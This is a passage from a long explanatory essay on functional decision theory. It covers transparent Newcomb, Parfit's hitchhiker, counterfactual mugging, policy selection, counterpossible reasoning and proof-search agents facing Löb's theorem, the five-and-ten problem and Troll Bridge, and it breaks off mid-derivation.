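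Suppose that she does have it. Let p be her probability for the lesion and r her probability that F₂ returns "smoke". Setting F₁ to "smoke" gives

p × 11,000 + (1 − p)(990,000 + 1,000r)

and setting it to "refrain" gives

p × 10,000 + (1 − p)(990,000 + 1,000r)

The probability of the lesion is p in both cases, so smoking is better by 1,000p dollars. The $1,000 is multiplied by p because F₁ controls her act only if she has the lesion. If p is one half and r is zero, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000.

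In other cases it is less clear whether the graph should have the extra arrow. Andy Egan imagined an agent who can press a button to kill all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she very much wants to live, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath may just mean being disposed to do such things. Her function then determines whether she is one, so she supposes that pressing the button would make her a psychopath, and she refrains. But if psychopathy is a brain condition that influences what people do, it resembles a lesion, and the graph should not have the arrow. The probabilities can be the same in both cases, so FDT's analysis depends on what psychopathy is.

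### Observations select the node

FDT also treats evidence differently from evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential and causal agents update their probabilities on what they have observed and then compare acts. In FDT's formula, the observation x appears only inside F(x). The agent uses x to identify which computation she is carrying out, and therefore which node to intervene on, but she does not condition the distribution on it.

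Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see into both boxes, shows the effect. The predictor, again 99 percent accurate, has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only box B *on seeing both boxes full*. Seeing that both are full, evidential and causal agents compare $1,001,000 for taking both with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, so they take both.

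A functional agent's graph has two function nodes, F(full) and F(empty). The prediction depends on F(full) and determines what she sees, which in turn determines which node controls her act. Because she sees a full box, she intervenes on F(full). Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty, in which case she would get $1,000.

| | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected utility |
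|---|---|---|---|
| F(full) = one box | B is full: $1,000,000 | B is empty: $1,000q | $990,000 + $10q |
| F(full) = both boxes | B is empty: $1,000q | B is full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the constant in the last entry.) Taking one box is better for every value of q. The correct value of q is 1, because taking both boxes on seeing an empty box gains her $1,000 and does not affect the prediction. With q = 1, the two figures are $990,010 and $11,000.

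She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see that the million is already in box B. In her hypothetical for taking both boxes, box B is probably empty. She still believes the box is full, but she is comparing two possible outputs of F(full), and one of them would usually have prevented her from seeing a full box. Whether this is a good reason to leave the $1,000 is disputed. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, calls taking both boxes the rational choice here.

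*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* reaches the same conclusion in another way. If the predictor is perfect, someone who sees a full box can infer that she will take only that box, so only one act is consistent with what she knows. The post recommends erasing the knowledge that the box is full. Two consistent possibilities then remain. The agent either sees a full box and takes only that box, for $1,000,000, or sees an empty one and takes both, for $1,000. Erasing the knowledge avoids a hypothetical that contradicts what she sees, but it changes the question from what an agent who sees a full box should do to which kind of agent ends up better off.

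Suppose the predictor instead filled box B whenever it expected the agent to end up taking one box. An agent who took one box if and only if she saw that box B was empty would then prove every prediction wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore propose that accurate predictions should depend on an agent's decision rule, meaning her response to each possible observation, and not directly on her act. If the prediction depended on the act while the act depended on what the prediction let her see, the causal graph would contain a cycle.

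They also separate FDT's updatelessness, which means choosing a decision rule without conditioning on what one has observed, from its logical notion of causation, under which changing one instance of a computation changes them all. They get six theories by combining these ingredients in every possible way.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
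| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| EDT without updating | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT without updating | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

FDT takes one box in the transparent problem only because it is updateless. CDT without updating also takes one box, because it evaluates changes to the agent's decision rule, which MacDermott and colleagues treat as something physical that influenced the prediction. The two theories differ in the twins' case. Changing the rule in one twin's head has no physical effect on the other twin, so CDT without updating defects. An FDT agent supposes that the computation the twins share has a different output in both rooms.

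The same treatment of evidence explains why a functional agent resists XOR blackmail. She does not condition on the message when it arrives. Instead, she compares the average loss of an agent that would pay, $100.2 million, with that of an agent that would refuse, $0.6 million. Paying would change in which cases the researcher writes, but not whether there is a scandal. A causal agent also refuses, but she imagines that if she paid, the message would still have come and any scandal would still be real. If there is a scandal, she is imagining that a perfect predictor wrongly predicted she would refuse.

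### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a problem with the same structure, and many people find functional decision theory's answer to it natural. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is safely in the city?

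Evidential and causal agents both refuse, because paying can no longer help them. If they know this about themselves in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves them there. A functional agent intervenes on the output of her function for the observation "I am in the city". If it returns "pay", she is rescued 99 percent of the time:

0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990

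If it returns "refuse", the driver takes her only by mistake:

0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −$990,000

So she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares say paying is precisely equivalent to taking one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, and we can confirm this from the payoffs. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the outcomes of the transparent Newcomb problem, and adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which act is best.

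| | Transparent Newcomb | Hitchhiker | Hitchhiker plus $1,001,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prediction, gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Good prediction, keeps $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Bad prediction | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The bottom row assumes that the agent takes both boxes when box B is empty. The hitchhiker has no corresponding choice, since nobody asks her for money in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the stories are told. The hitchhiker's story emphasizes the danger of dying rather than the money, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. For anyone who values keeping promises, that betrayal could be a real difference between the two problems, but the payoffs in the table don't include it.

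Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory handles Parfit's hitchhiker with a narrower rule. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an agent who already knows some consequences of her function's output recalculates what they would have been under a different output. Being in the city is one of those consequences, so she does not hold it fixed.

That rule does not cover everything an agent might observe. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, she starts with $100. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent who used only the narrower rule would hold that result fixed and refuse to pay, because the result does not depend on her decision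 function.

Dai's program never conditions on heads, so it averages the payoffs over both outcomes of the coin. If the predictor is perfect, returning "pay" on heads leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Returning "refuse" leaves her with $100 either way. The program therefore pays on heads, even though that input rules out the tails payment. FDT gives the same answer, because its formula does not condition on the coin either.

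### Choosing an act or a whole policy

The formula selects one output for the observation the agent actually made. She could instead select a policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might have made, and then perform the act it assigns to her actual observation. Soares and Fallenstein treat policy selection and logical counterfactuals as separate advances in decision theory, and an agent can adopt either without the other.

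In the transparent Newcomb problem there are four policies.

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| one box | both boxes | $990,010 |
| one box | one box | $990,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $11,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $10,010 |

The best policy prescribes the same acts as the formula does when the agent applies it to each observation separately, because the best act on one observation does not depend on what she would do on the other. The best act is to take one box on seeing a full box and both on seeing an empty one.

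The two methods can select different outputs when the best output for one observation depends on the output for another. As *updateless decision theory* recounts, Dai noticed that his first version, which selected outputs one at a time, could fail to coordinate. Suppose two identical agents receive different labels, 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. The agent labelled 1 considers setting F(1) to A and then to B. She values A at $10 times the probability that F(2) is B, and B at $10 times the probability that F(2) is A. If she has no reason to expect one more than the other, both options are worth $5. The agent labelled 2 faces the same tie, so if both break ties alphabetically, they choose A and get nothing.

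Dai's remedy was to choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a choice of the mapping f that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent makes this calculation before using any input, and then returns f(x). In the labelling game, the mappings "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are each worth $10 to each agent, and the other two are worth nothing. The best two still tie, but both agents now compare the same list of mappings and break the tie in the same way. They select the same mapping, apply it to different labels and choose differently.

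Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to select policies. They present the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. The only change their formula needs is for the agent to intervene on a node for her function's whole policy instead of a node for its output on x.

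## Supposing that an algorithm returns what it does not return

To evaluate an act under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent supposes that her decision function F returns it on her input x. But F returns the same act on x in every possible world. If F returns "one box" on x, it can no more return "both boxes" on x than 6288 + 1048 can equal 7337. So whenever she considers an act that she will not choose, she uses a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent is logically or mathematically impossible. An agent who uses causal decision theory and supposes "I take both boxes" imagines an event that could have happened. Under determinism, her supposition leads to a contradiction only if she also holds fixed both the past and the laws, whereas "F returns 'both boxes' on x" is impossible by itself.

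On Lewis's account, a counterfactual is false only if its consequent is false in some closest world where its antecedent is true. An impossible antecedent is true in no possible world, so a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent, called a counterpossible, is true whatever its consequent is. Philosophers call this view vacuism. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, quote Lewis's suggestion that one might respond to an impossible antecedent with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

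Vacuism would make it impossible to compare acts. Suppose that F returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem and the agent is evaluating "both boxes". The possible payoffs are $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. For each of them, it is vacuously true that she would get it if F returned "both boxes". Each therefore has probability 1, and the expected utility formula gives $2,002,000. Every other act that F does not return, such as burning both boxes, gets the same figure. The act F returns is worth $990,000, so every rejected act looks better than the chosen one. The problem remains if she has yet to work out what F returns. If she thinks the two outputs equally likely, each of the four payoffs has a probability of at least one half given "both boxes", and the four probabilities add up to 2.5.

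### Does everything follow from an impossibility?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a reason to fear that the agent's suppositions would work this way. Mathematicians suppose impossible things whenever they prove something by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a larger one, and conclude that there is no largest prime. In such proofs they accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is absurd. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By this standard, if F returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

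Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, denies that we can settle what would be true under a supposition by deriving it from that supposition. Suppose that an electron in a distant galaxy both had and lacked a negative charge. In classical logic, it follows that all Australians vote for the Greens. Nolan thinks it is false that they would vote that way if there were such an electron, because nobody would have noticed it. He also points to disputes over the axioms of set theory. If mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side believes something impossible. Yet each side can work out what would be true if the other were right, and neither concludes that 1 would equal 2.

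*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) adds an example from computing. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. The description would still seem right even if someone proved that P does not equal NP.

Vacuists try to explain away these judgements as being about what speakers convey, not what is true. Huang and Wen (2026) note in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* that the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends vacuism because it preserves a stronger logic. Even if vacuists are right about English, an agent who follows FDT needs a way to suppose an impossible output without everything following from it. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that philosophers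 already have several candidates, which he sorts into three families.

### Impossible worlds ordered by similarity

Nolan keeps Lewis's rule about closest worlds but adds impossible worlds, which we can think of as sets of sentences that could not all be true. His main example is Thomas Hobbes's attempt to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved this impossible. In one impossible world where Hobbes succeeds, he keeps his success secret and everything else is much as it was. In another, every sentence is true. The first world is far more like ours, and in it sick children in the mountains of South America don't care about his geometry. So it is true that they would not have cared if he had squared the circle, and false that every sentence would have been true.

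An agent facing Newcomb's problem can try the same method. Suppose again that F returns "one box" and the opaque box is full. In one impossible world where F returns "both boxes", the predictor still gets "one box" when it computes F, so the box is still full. In another, the predictor computes F correctly and leaves the box empty. The first world matches ours in what the box contains, and the second in how reliably the predictor computes F. FDT requires the second world to be closer to ours. Similarity alone doesn't guarantee that, and a causal theorist could accept impossible worlds but rank the first one closer.

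Nolan's account also gives up some logical inferences. Suppose that only two things were the case: that there was a red rose, and that there was a red apple. He denies that some flower would then be the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third thing. So what follows from the truths of an impossible world need not be true there. An agent who has to add up payoffs inside her hypothetical needs such failures to be limited enough that her sums still hold. Nolan expects that they usually will be. For example, he thinks that if he proved that π was rational, he would become rich, and he sees nothing wrong with inferring that he would then own more than five dollars' worth of property.

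He also tentatively suggests that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. This rule, which he calls the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, leaves ordinary counterfactuals unchanged, though he suspects it sometimes fails.

Huang and Wen try to limit the damage by separating impossible worlds where classical logic holds from those that contain outright contradictions. Gold, for example, has atomic number 79 and, on a common view, could not have had any other. But we can suppose that it had atomic number 50 and still reason classically, perhaps concluding that it would still be a metal, so they put such worlds in the region where classical logic holds. It is less clear where a false output of F belongs. It contradicts the axioms of arithmetic together with the definition of F, so to stay in the classical region, the agent would have to give up one of the axioms or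 change the definition.

### Dependence graphs with mathematical nodes

Other accounts extend causal graphs with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. FDT uses such a graph. The agent overwrites the value of one node and recomputes only the nodes downstream of it. She avoids deriving every statement because she does not work out what follows logically from the false output.

Soares and Fallenstein draw such a graph for a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The graph has a node for the program's output, with arrows to both copies' acts. Setting that node to "cooperate" therefore gives each copy 2, and setting it to "defect" gives each copy 1.

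They also describe an opponent that does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph needs another node, a random variable that determines whether the opponent matches her. Setting the program's output to "cooperate" gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and setting it to "defect" gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperation is better as long as the opponent matches her more than 75 percent of the time. The agent therefore needs to know how strong the dependence is as well as whether it exists.

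### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek and Jerzak start from an argument about Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto has not, so it lost its status. A defender of the decision might say that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres, Eris, Haumea and Makemake would be planets too. She means that if the definition did not include this requirement, Pluto would qualify and so would the other four, which is true. She is reasoning with ordinary logic about the actual solar system and changing only the meaning of "planet". Her claim would be false if we kept the new definition and imagined Pluto with a clear orbit, because a change to Pluto's orbit would not clear the others'.

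Kocurek and Jerzak hold that a counterfactual with a logically impossible antecedent is trivially true unless the speaker changes what some of its words mean. A speaker who supposes that some sentence is both true and not true, for example, is changing the meaning of "and" or "not". If she keeps the classical meanings, anything follows. They prove that, in the basic language of counterfactuals, their account validates the same inferences as an account that uses impossible worlds. They prefer their own because any set of sentences can be true at an impossible world, whereas under a changed interpretation the truth of a complex sentence still depends on its parts.

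Kocurek recommends this approach to functional decision theorists. An agent who supposes that F returns "both boxes" would interpret "F" as a different function that does return this. Reinterpreting "F" does not change what is in the boxes, so she must also suppose a world in which the predictor has computed the new function. The account allows a supposition to change both the interpretation and the world. In another example from Kocurek and Jerzak, someone says that if Pluto counted as a planet, astronomers would have more planets than they could follow. The speaker supposes both a new definition of "planet" and a world in which astronomers have more work. But many pairs of an interpretation and a world make the supposition about F true, including pairs in which the predictor computed the old function. Kocurek says that context determines which pairs are reasonable, and he concedes that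 the problem of counterpossibles therefore remains in a sense.

### Do the probabilities still add up?

Schwarz also worries that supposing something impossible may not leave the agent with a probability distribution, which she needs to calculate an expected utility. Presumably she remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she supposes that F returns "both boxes". But elementary arithmetic entails that F returns "one box", so she is certain of arithmetic and also certain that something it entails is false, which the probability axioms forbid.

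Kocurek restates the worry with a plain contradiction. Let P\* be the agent's probabilities when she supposes "A and not A", so that P\*(A and not A) = 1. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so P\*(A) = 1 and P\*(not A) = 1. But the probability axioms require that P\*(not A) = 1 − P\*(A) = 0. If the weights in an expected utility calculation add up to more than 1 for some acts, adding the same amount to every payoff can change which act has the highest expected utility.

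He replies that "not" has two meanings here. The theorist uses it to state the axioms, and in that language it is always classical, so "not A" is true at a world exactly when A isn't true there. The agent uses it in the language in which she thinks, where it may break classical rules. Her "not A" is just another sentence, which an impossible world may contain alongside A. So P\* can give 1 to the agent's "A and not A" and 0 to the theorist's, and still obey every axiom as the theorist states it.

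This also answers Schwarz's version, since a world may contain the axioms of arithmetic without containing everything that follows from them. But the agent must then give up some deductions inside her hypothetical. The theorist must also ensure that each world has exactly one payoff, because a world where the agent gets $1,000 and also gets nothing has no obvious utility.

Schwarz raised the point partly because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem about expected utility covers FDT, and the theorem assumes that supposing an act leaves the probabilities coherent. He also has a second objection to that claim, which Kocurek's distinction does not address. The theorem also assumes that an agent who supposes an act is certain, under that supposition, that she performs it. But an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing a blackmailer will probably conclude that nobody blackmails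 her, and therefore that she does not refuse anyone.

### Whichever algorithm I run

Kocurek also questions whether the agent needs counterpossibles. Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 4,817. The number 4,817 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because a different number could have won. "My algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way. If it names the particular function the agent actually runs, it could not have returned anything else. If it means whichever algorithm she runs, it could have, because she could have run a different one.

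Yudkowsky and Soares use the first reading. Kocurek argues that the second usually suits people better, because they don't know which function describes their own decision-making and have to account for that uncertainty. The second reading also gives FDT's usual advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, for example, we suppose that the agent's algorithm is one that takes both boxes. This is possible, and if it were so, the predictor would probably have foreseen the choice and left the opaque box empty.

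The two readings coincide for an agent who is certain that she would be running the same function whatever it returned. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. It conflicts with Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which a possible world where she runs another algorithm is closer than an impossible one where her own algorithm returns a different output. Kocurek thinks that few people satisfy the assumption, except perhaps after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or because they are utterly convinced of some decision theory. The assumption is more plausible for an artificial agent that can read its own source code, and the developers of FDT had such agents in mind.

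An agent that has read its own code can still ask what would have happened if it had run a different program, just as someone who knows she stayed at home can ask what would have happened if she had gone out. The agent faces a counterpossible only if it holds its program fixed while supposing a different output. Schwarz asks why it should hold the program fixed, and suggests that it instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition is contingent, and it does not matter whether such agents follow FDT.

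His version also keeps a supposition about one problem from changing what we suppose about another. Suppose FDT recommends one act in this problem and another act in a different problem. If imagining a different recommendation here also changed the recommendation there, an agent might choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act there. His version supposes only that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, so the recommendation in the other problem stays fixed.

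The contingent suppositions look less helpful in the twins' prisoner's dilemma, which Kocurek does not include among his examples. In the closest possible world where the agent runs a different algorithm, her twin may well still run the old one, because neither twin's algorithm causes the other's. To get FDT's advice, she must also hold fixed that both run the same algorithm. Lewis would not grant that, since he thinks the other player would have done the same thing whatever she did. These suppositions therefore spare the agent from supposing something impossible, but they do not settle the dispute between causal and functional theorists.

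In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, the agent supposes that a function f returns b by finding a similar function f′ that does return b and substituting it for f in every process that depends on f. Both twins then run f′, so nothing impossible happens. The post doesn't specify how similar f′ must be, and the agent must first know which processes depend on f.

### Learning what depends on the algorithm

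Pearl's methods can supply such a list for causes. They work because causes vary. Some people smoke and others don't, so an investigator can compare them, and in an experiment she can decide who gets which treatment. But the output of F on x is always the same, so no data set includes a case where it was different, and no experimenter can change it. If she alters a machine that computes F so that it returns something else on x, the machine no longer computes F.

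The agent can still collect some evidence by varying the input. If two calculators have given the same answers to thousands of sums, they probably both compute addition. If she breaks one and the other keeps working as before, the second was not copying the first. But calculators that have given the same answer to every sum anyone has tried may give different answers to a longer one, and the agent needs to know about the particular decision she faces.

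In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the biggest open problem in FDT is the lack of a method for detecting these dependencies in raw data. He can still apply the theory to simple problems because he knows enough about the players to draw the graph himself. In the prisoner's dilemma, he gives FDT twins a shared node. When an FDT agent faces an agent that follows causal decision theory, he leaves the opponent's act unconnected to the FDT agent's function, and the FDT agent defects. An agent with only a record of past moves would have to infer the graph itself.

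Soares and Fallenstein explain why this is hard. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine even if someone had written it in a different programming language or deliberately disguised it. No general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function, so any method will sometimes fail. The agent would also need to account for programs that are not copies, such as the opponent that matches it 80 percent of the time. An agent that missed this connection would defect and average 1.4 instead of 1.6. The hardest cases are programs that never refer to the agent's algorithm but still correlate with it, and agents that rely on a flawed model of it. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that there is always a fact about how such programs would behave if the agent's algorithm returned something else.

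More recently, Kocurek also reports that no method exists for discovering these dependencies. He doubts that any single graph or similarity ordering works in every case, and suggests building them for particular applications. Artificial agents might learn, through ordinary machine learning, which graphs earn them the most across typical situations. In Newcomb's problem, agents whose graph links the prediction to their function would end up far richer than agents without that link, so training that compared whole agents would favour the link. A single learner that compares its own acts may not find the link, since Bell and colleagues showed that such learners can settle on taking both boxes when the predictor responds to their policy. A graph that earned the most in training could still be wrong about a kind of opponent the agent had never met.

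Huang and Wen's logic does not fill the gap either. It includes a function that selects the relevant worlds for each supposition, but their axioms constrain that function only loosely. The agent has to know already whether the predictor's box is empty in the selected worlds.

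## Deriving counterfactuals by proof search

Functional decision theory needs a graph of what depends on the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein describe a method that doesn't need this graph. An agent with the complete code of its environment, including the agent's own code, can look for a proof of what the environment returns if the agent returns a given act. Such a proof accounts for every copy of the agent in the environment, so nobody has to find the copies first.

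Vladimir Slepnev had already described a simple agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The world is a program that calls the agent's program and returns a payoff, and the agent can read both. Here are the two programs for Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's code:

```
world():
    box_A = 1,000
    box_B = 1,000,000 if agent() = "one box", otherwise 0
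    return box_B if agent() = "one box", otherwise box_A + box_B

agent():
    for each act a and payoff u:
        look for a proof, up to a fixed length, that
        agent() = a implies world() = u
    return the act with the highest payoff found
```

In the world program, the line for box B contains the prediction and the last line contains the choice, and both call agent(). If agent() returns "one box", box B is full and the world returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns "both boxes", box B is empty and the world returns 1,000. The agent can prove both implications from the world's code without examining its own, so it takes one box. If the predictor ran a differently written program, the agent could still succeed by proving that the two programs return the same act.

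These implications use the "if" of elementary logic, so "if the agent takes both boxes, the world returns a billion" is true simply because the agent takes one box. But the agent cannot prove this implication. If it could, it would take both boxes and get $1,000, so it would have proved something false from its axioms. Nor can it prove that taking both yields $5. Together with the proof that taking both yields $1,000, this would let it prove that it does not take both, and from that it could prove the implication about the billion. The agent cannot use this argument to predict its own choice, because the argument assumes that its axioms are consistent. Those axioms are usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers that can also prove facts about programs, and Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

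### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P" only for sentences P that PA also proves.

The proof uses the self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. PA can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives P, so P is provable. We are assuming that if P is provable then P is true, so P is true. We have shown "if L is provable, then P", which is L itself. So L is provable, and P follows. Gödel's result is the special case where P is "0 = 1".

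*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows how Löb's theorem can make an agent choose $5 over $10. The agent receives whichever amount it takes. It searches for a long time for a proof that taking the $5 yields one amount and taking the $10 yields a smaller one. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

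No such proof seems possible. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent searches long enough to find a proof of P, or of another sentence that favours the $5. It therefore takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" has a false antecedent. The second half of P is true as well.
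5. So if P is provable, then P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That implication is true only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking would not help the agent, because every step of its reasoning is valid.

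Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies the steps that can fail. His agent looks for each act's payoff separately. Deriving the bad result requires PA to prove that if there is a proof that the $10 yields nothing, the agent will find it before any proof that the $10 yields something else. This derivation can't always work, because a parallel derivation would then show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

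### Repairs and their costs

Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $10 only if its search fails. It could instead search for a proof of any pair of payoffs, starting with the shortest proofs, and would then take the $10 because the honest proofs are very short. But Slepnev shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that this change does not always work. If the world does a long calculation before paying out the $10, the honest proof has to cover that calculation and becomes longer. The spurious proof can leave it out and stays about the same length, so the agent may find it first. Slepnev also describes a program that gives the agent a valid proof that leads it to take the $5.

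Slepnev's original agent collects all proofs up to a length limit before it acts. This helps only if the non-spurious proofs are short enough, and the agent cannot tell from the world's code what limit to use.

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov then proposed a rule known as playing chicken with the universe, which Slepnev set out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some act. If so, it immediately takes that act. PA would then have proved a falsehood, so if PA proves only truths, it never proves that the agent will not take an act. This also eliminates spurious proofs, because a proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, combined with the proof that it yields $10, would imply that the agent does not take the $10.

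To apply the rule, the agent has to know whether a proof of any length exists. Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop, including one that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one. No computer can do this for every program, but Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best act, not to build a practical agent. According to *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, even an oracle is not enough if payoffs can be any real numbers, because the agent then cannot always tell which of two payoffs is higher.

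Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. But he also proves that a simple class of agents needs something similar. These agents use an oracle to check the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order, and they record the first one that PA proves. If an agent checks $5 first for the five and $0 first for the ten, it takes the $5. If it checks the highest possible payoff first for both, it takes the $10. With this order, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for any act that PA had ruled out, so the effect is much the same as that of the chicken rule. For these agents, no other order guarantees the best act whatever the payoffs are.

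Soares and Fallenstein use this order in their version. In their prisoner's dilemma between copies of one program, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its two acts yields 3, the highest payoff. There is none, because the other copy always does the same. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

The method fails when the agent uses it to evaluate a different program. Suppose a program always returns "low", and high, medium and low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not return "medium", and therefore proves that if it returns "medium", it gets 3. If the method checks medium before high, it selects medium as the program's best act. An agent that evaluates itself avoids this mistake only because it would take the selected act, making the statement that it does not take that act false. So even where the method works, its success does not show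 that logical implication captures what would happen if a program returned something else.

More powerful proof search can also be a disadvantage. In a game of Slepnev's that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows that the agent can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent proves that she writes 9, so it writes 1, which is the most it can still get.

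A further version needs no oracle. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev replaces the programs with sentences in a modal logic, which has a symbol for "it is provable that". In Newcomb's problem, the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. It takes one box if that provably yields both prizes. Otherwise it takes both boxes if that provably yields both prizes. Otherwise it takes one box if that provably yields only the million, and so on. The third condition is the first to hold, so the agent takes one box. An ordinary computer can always work out which sentences of this logic are provable. The agent does not need a separate chicken rule because it checks the best outcomes first. The method works only if the problem can be expressed in terms of provability, with a finite list of outcomes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applies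 the same logic to programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. It does so because the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves. Without the theorem, the five-and-ten derivation stops at step 5. But an agent that learned its own choice in some other way could still prove any claim about the alternatives.

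Making the agent unsure of itself is not enough either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble within that 95 percent. The agent could occasionally act at random to learn what each act yields, but a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. They imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would not hire someone who steals on purpose. If the applicant learns about theft only from her random acts, she will think stealing is profitable.

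### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found that agents which avoid spurious proofs can still fall for another argument that uses Löb's theorem. In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Abram Demski presents it as a story about a troll who blows up a bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this if PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10 and staying put is worth 0. Suppose the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. PA can then reason as follows:

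1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10.
3. PA therefore proves that crossing yields two different payoffs, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this by following the agent's code. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
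6. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.
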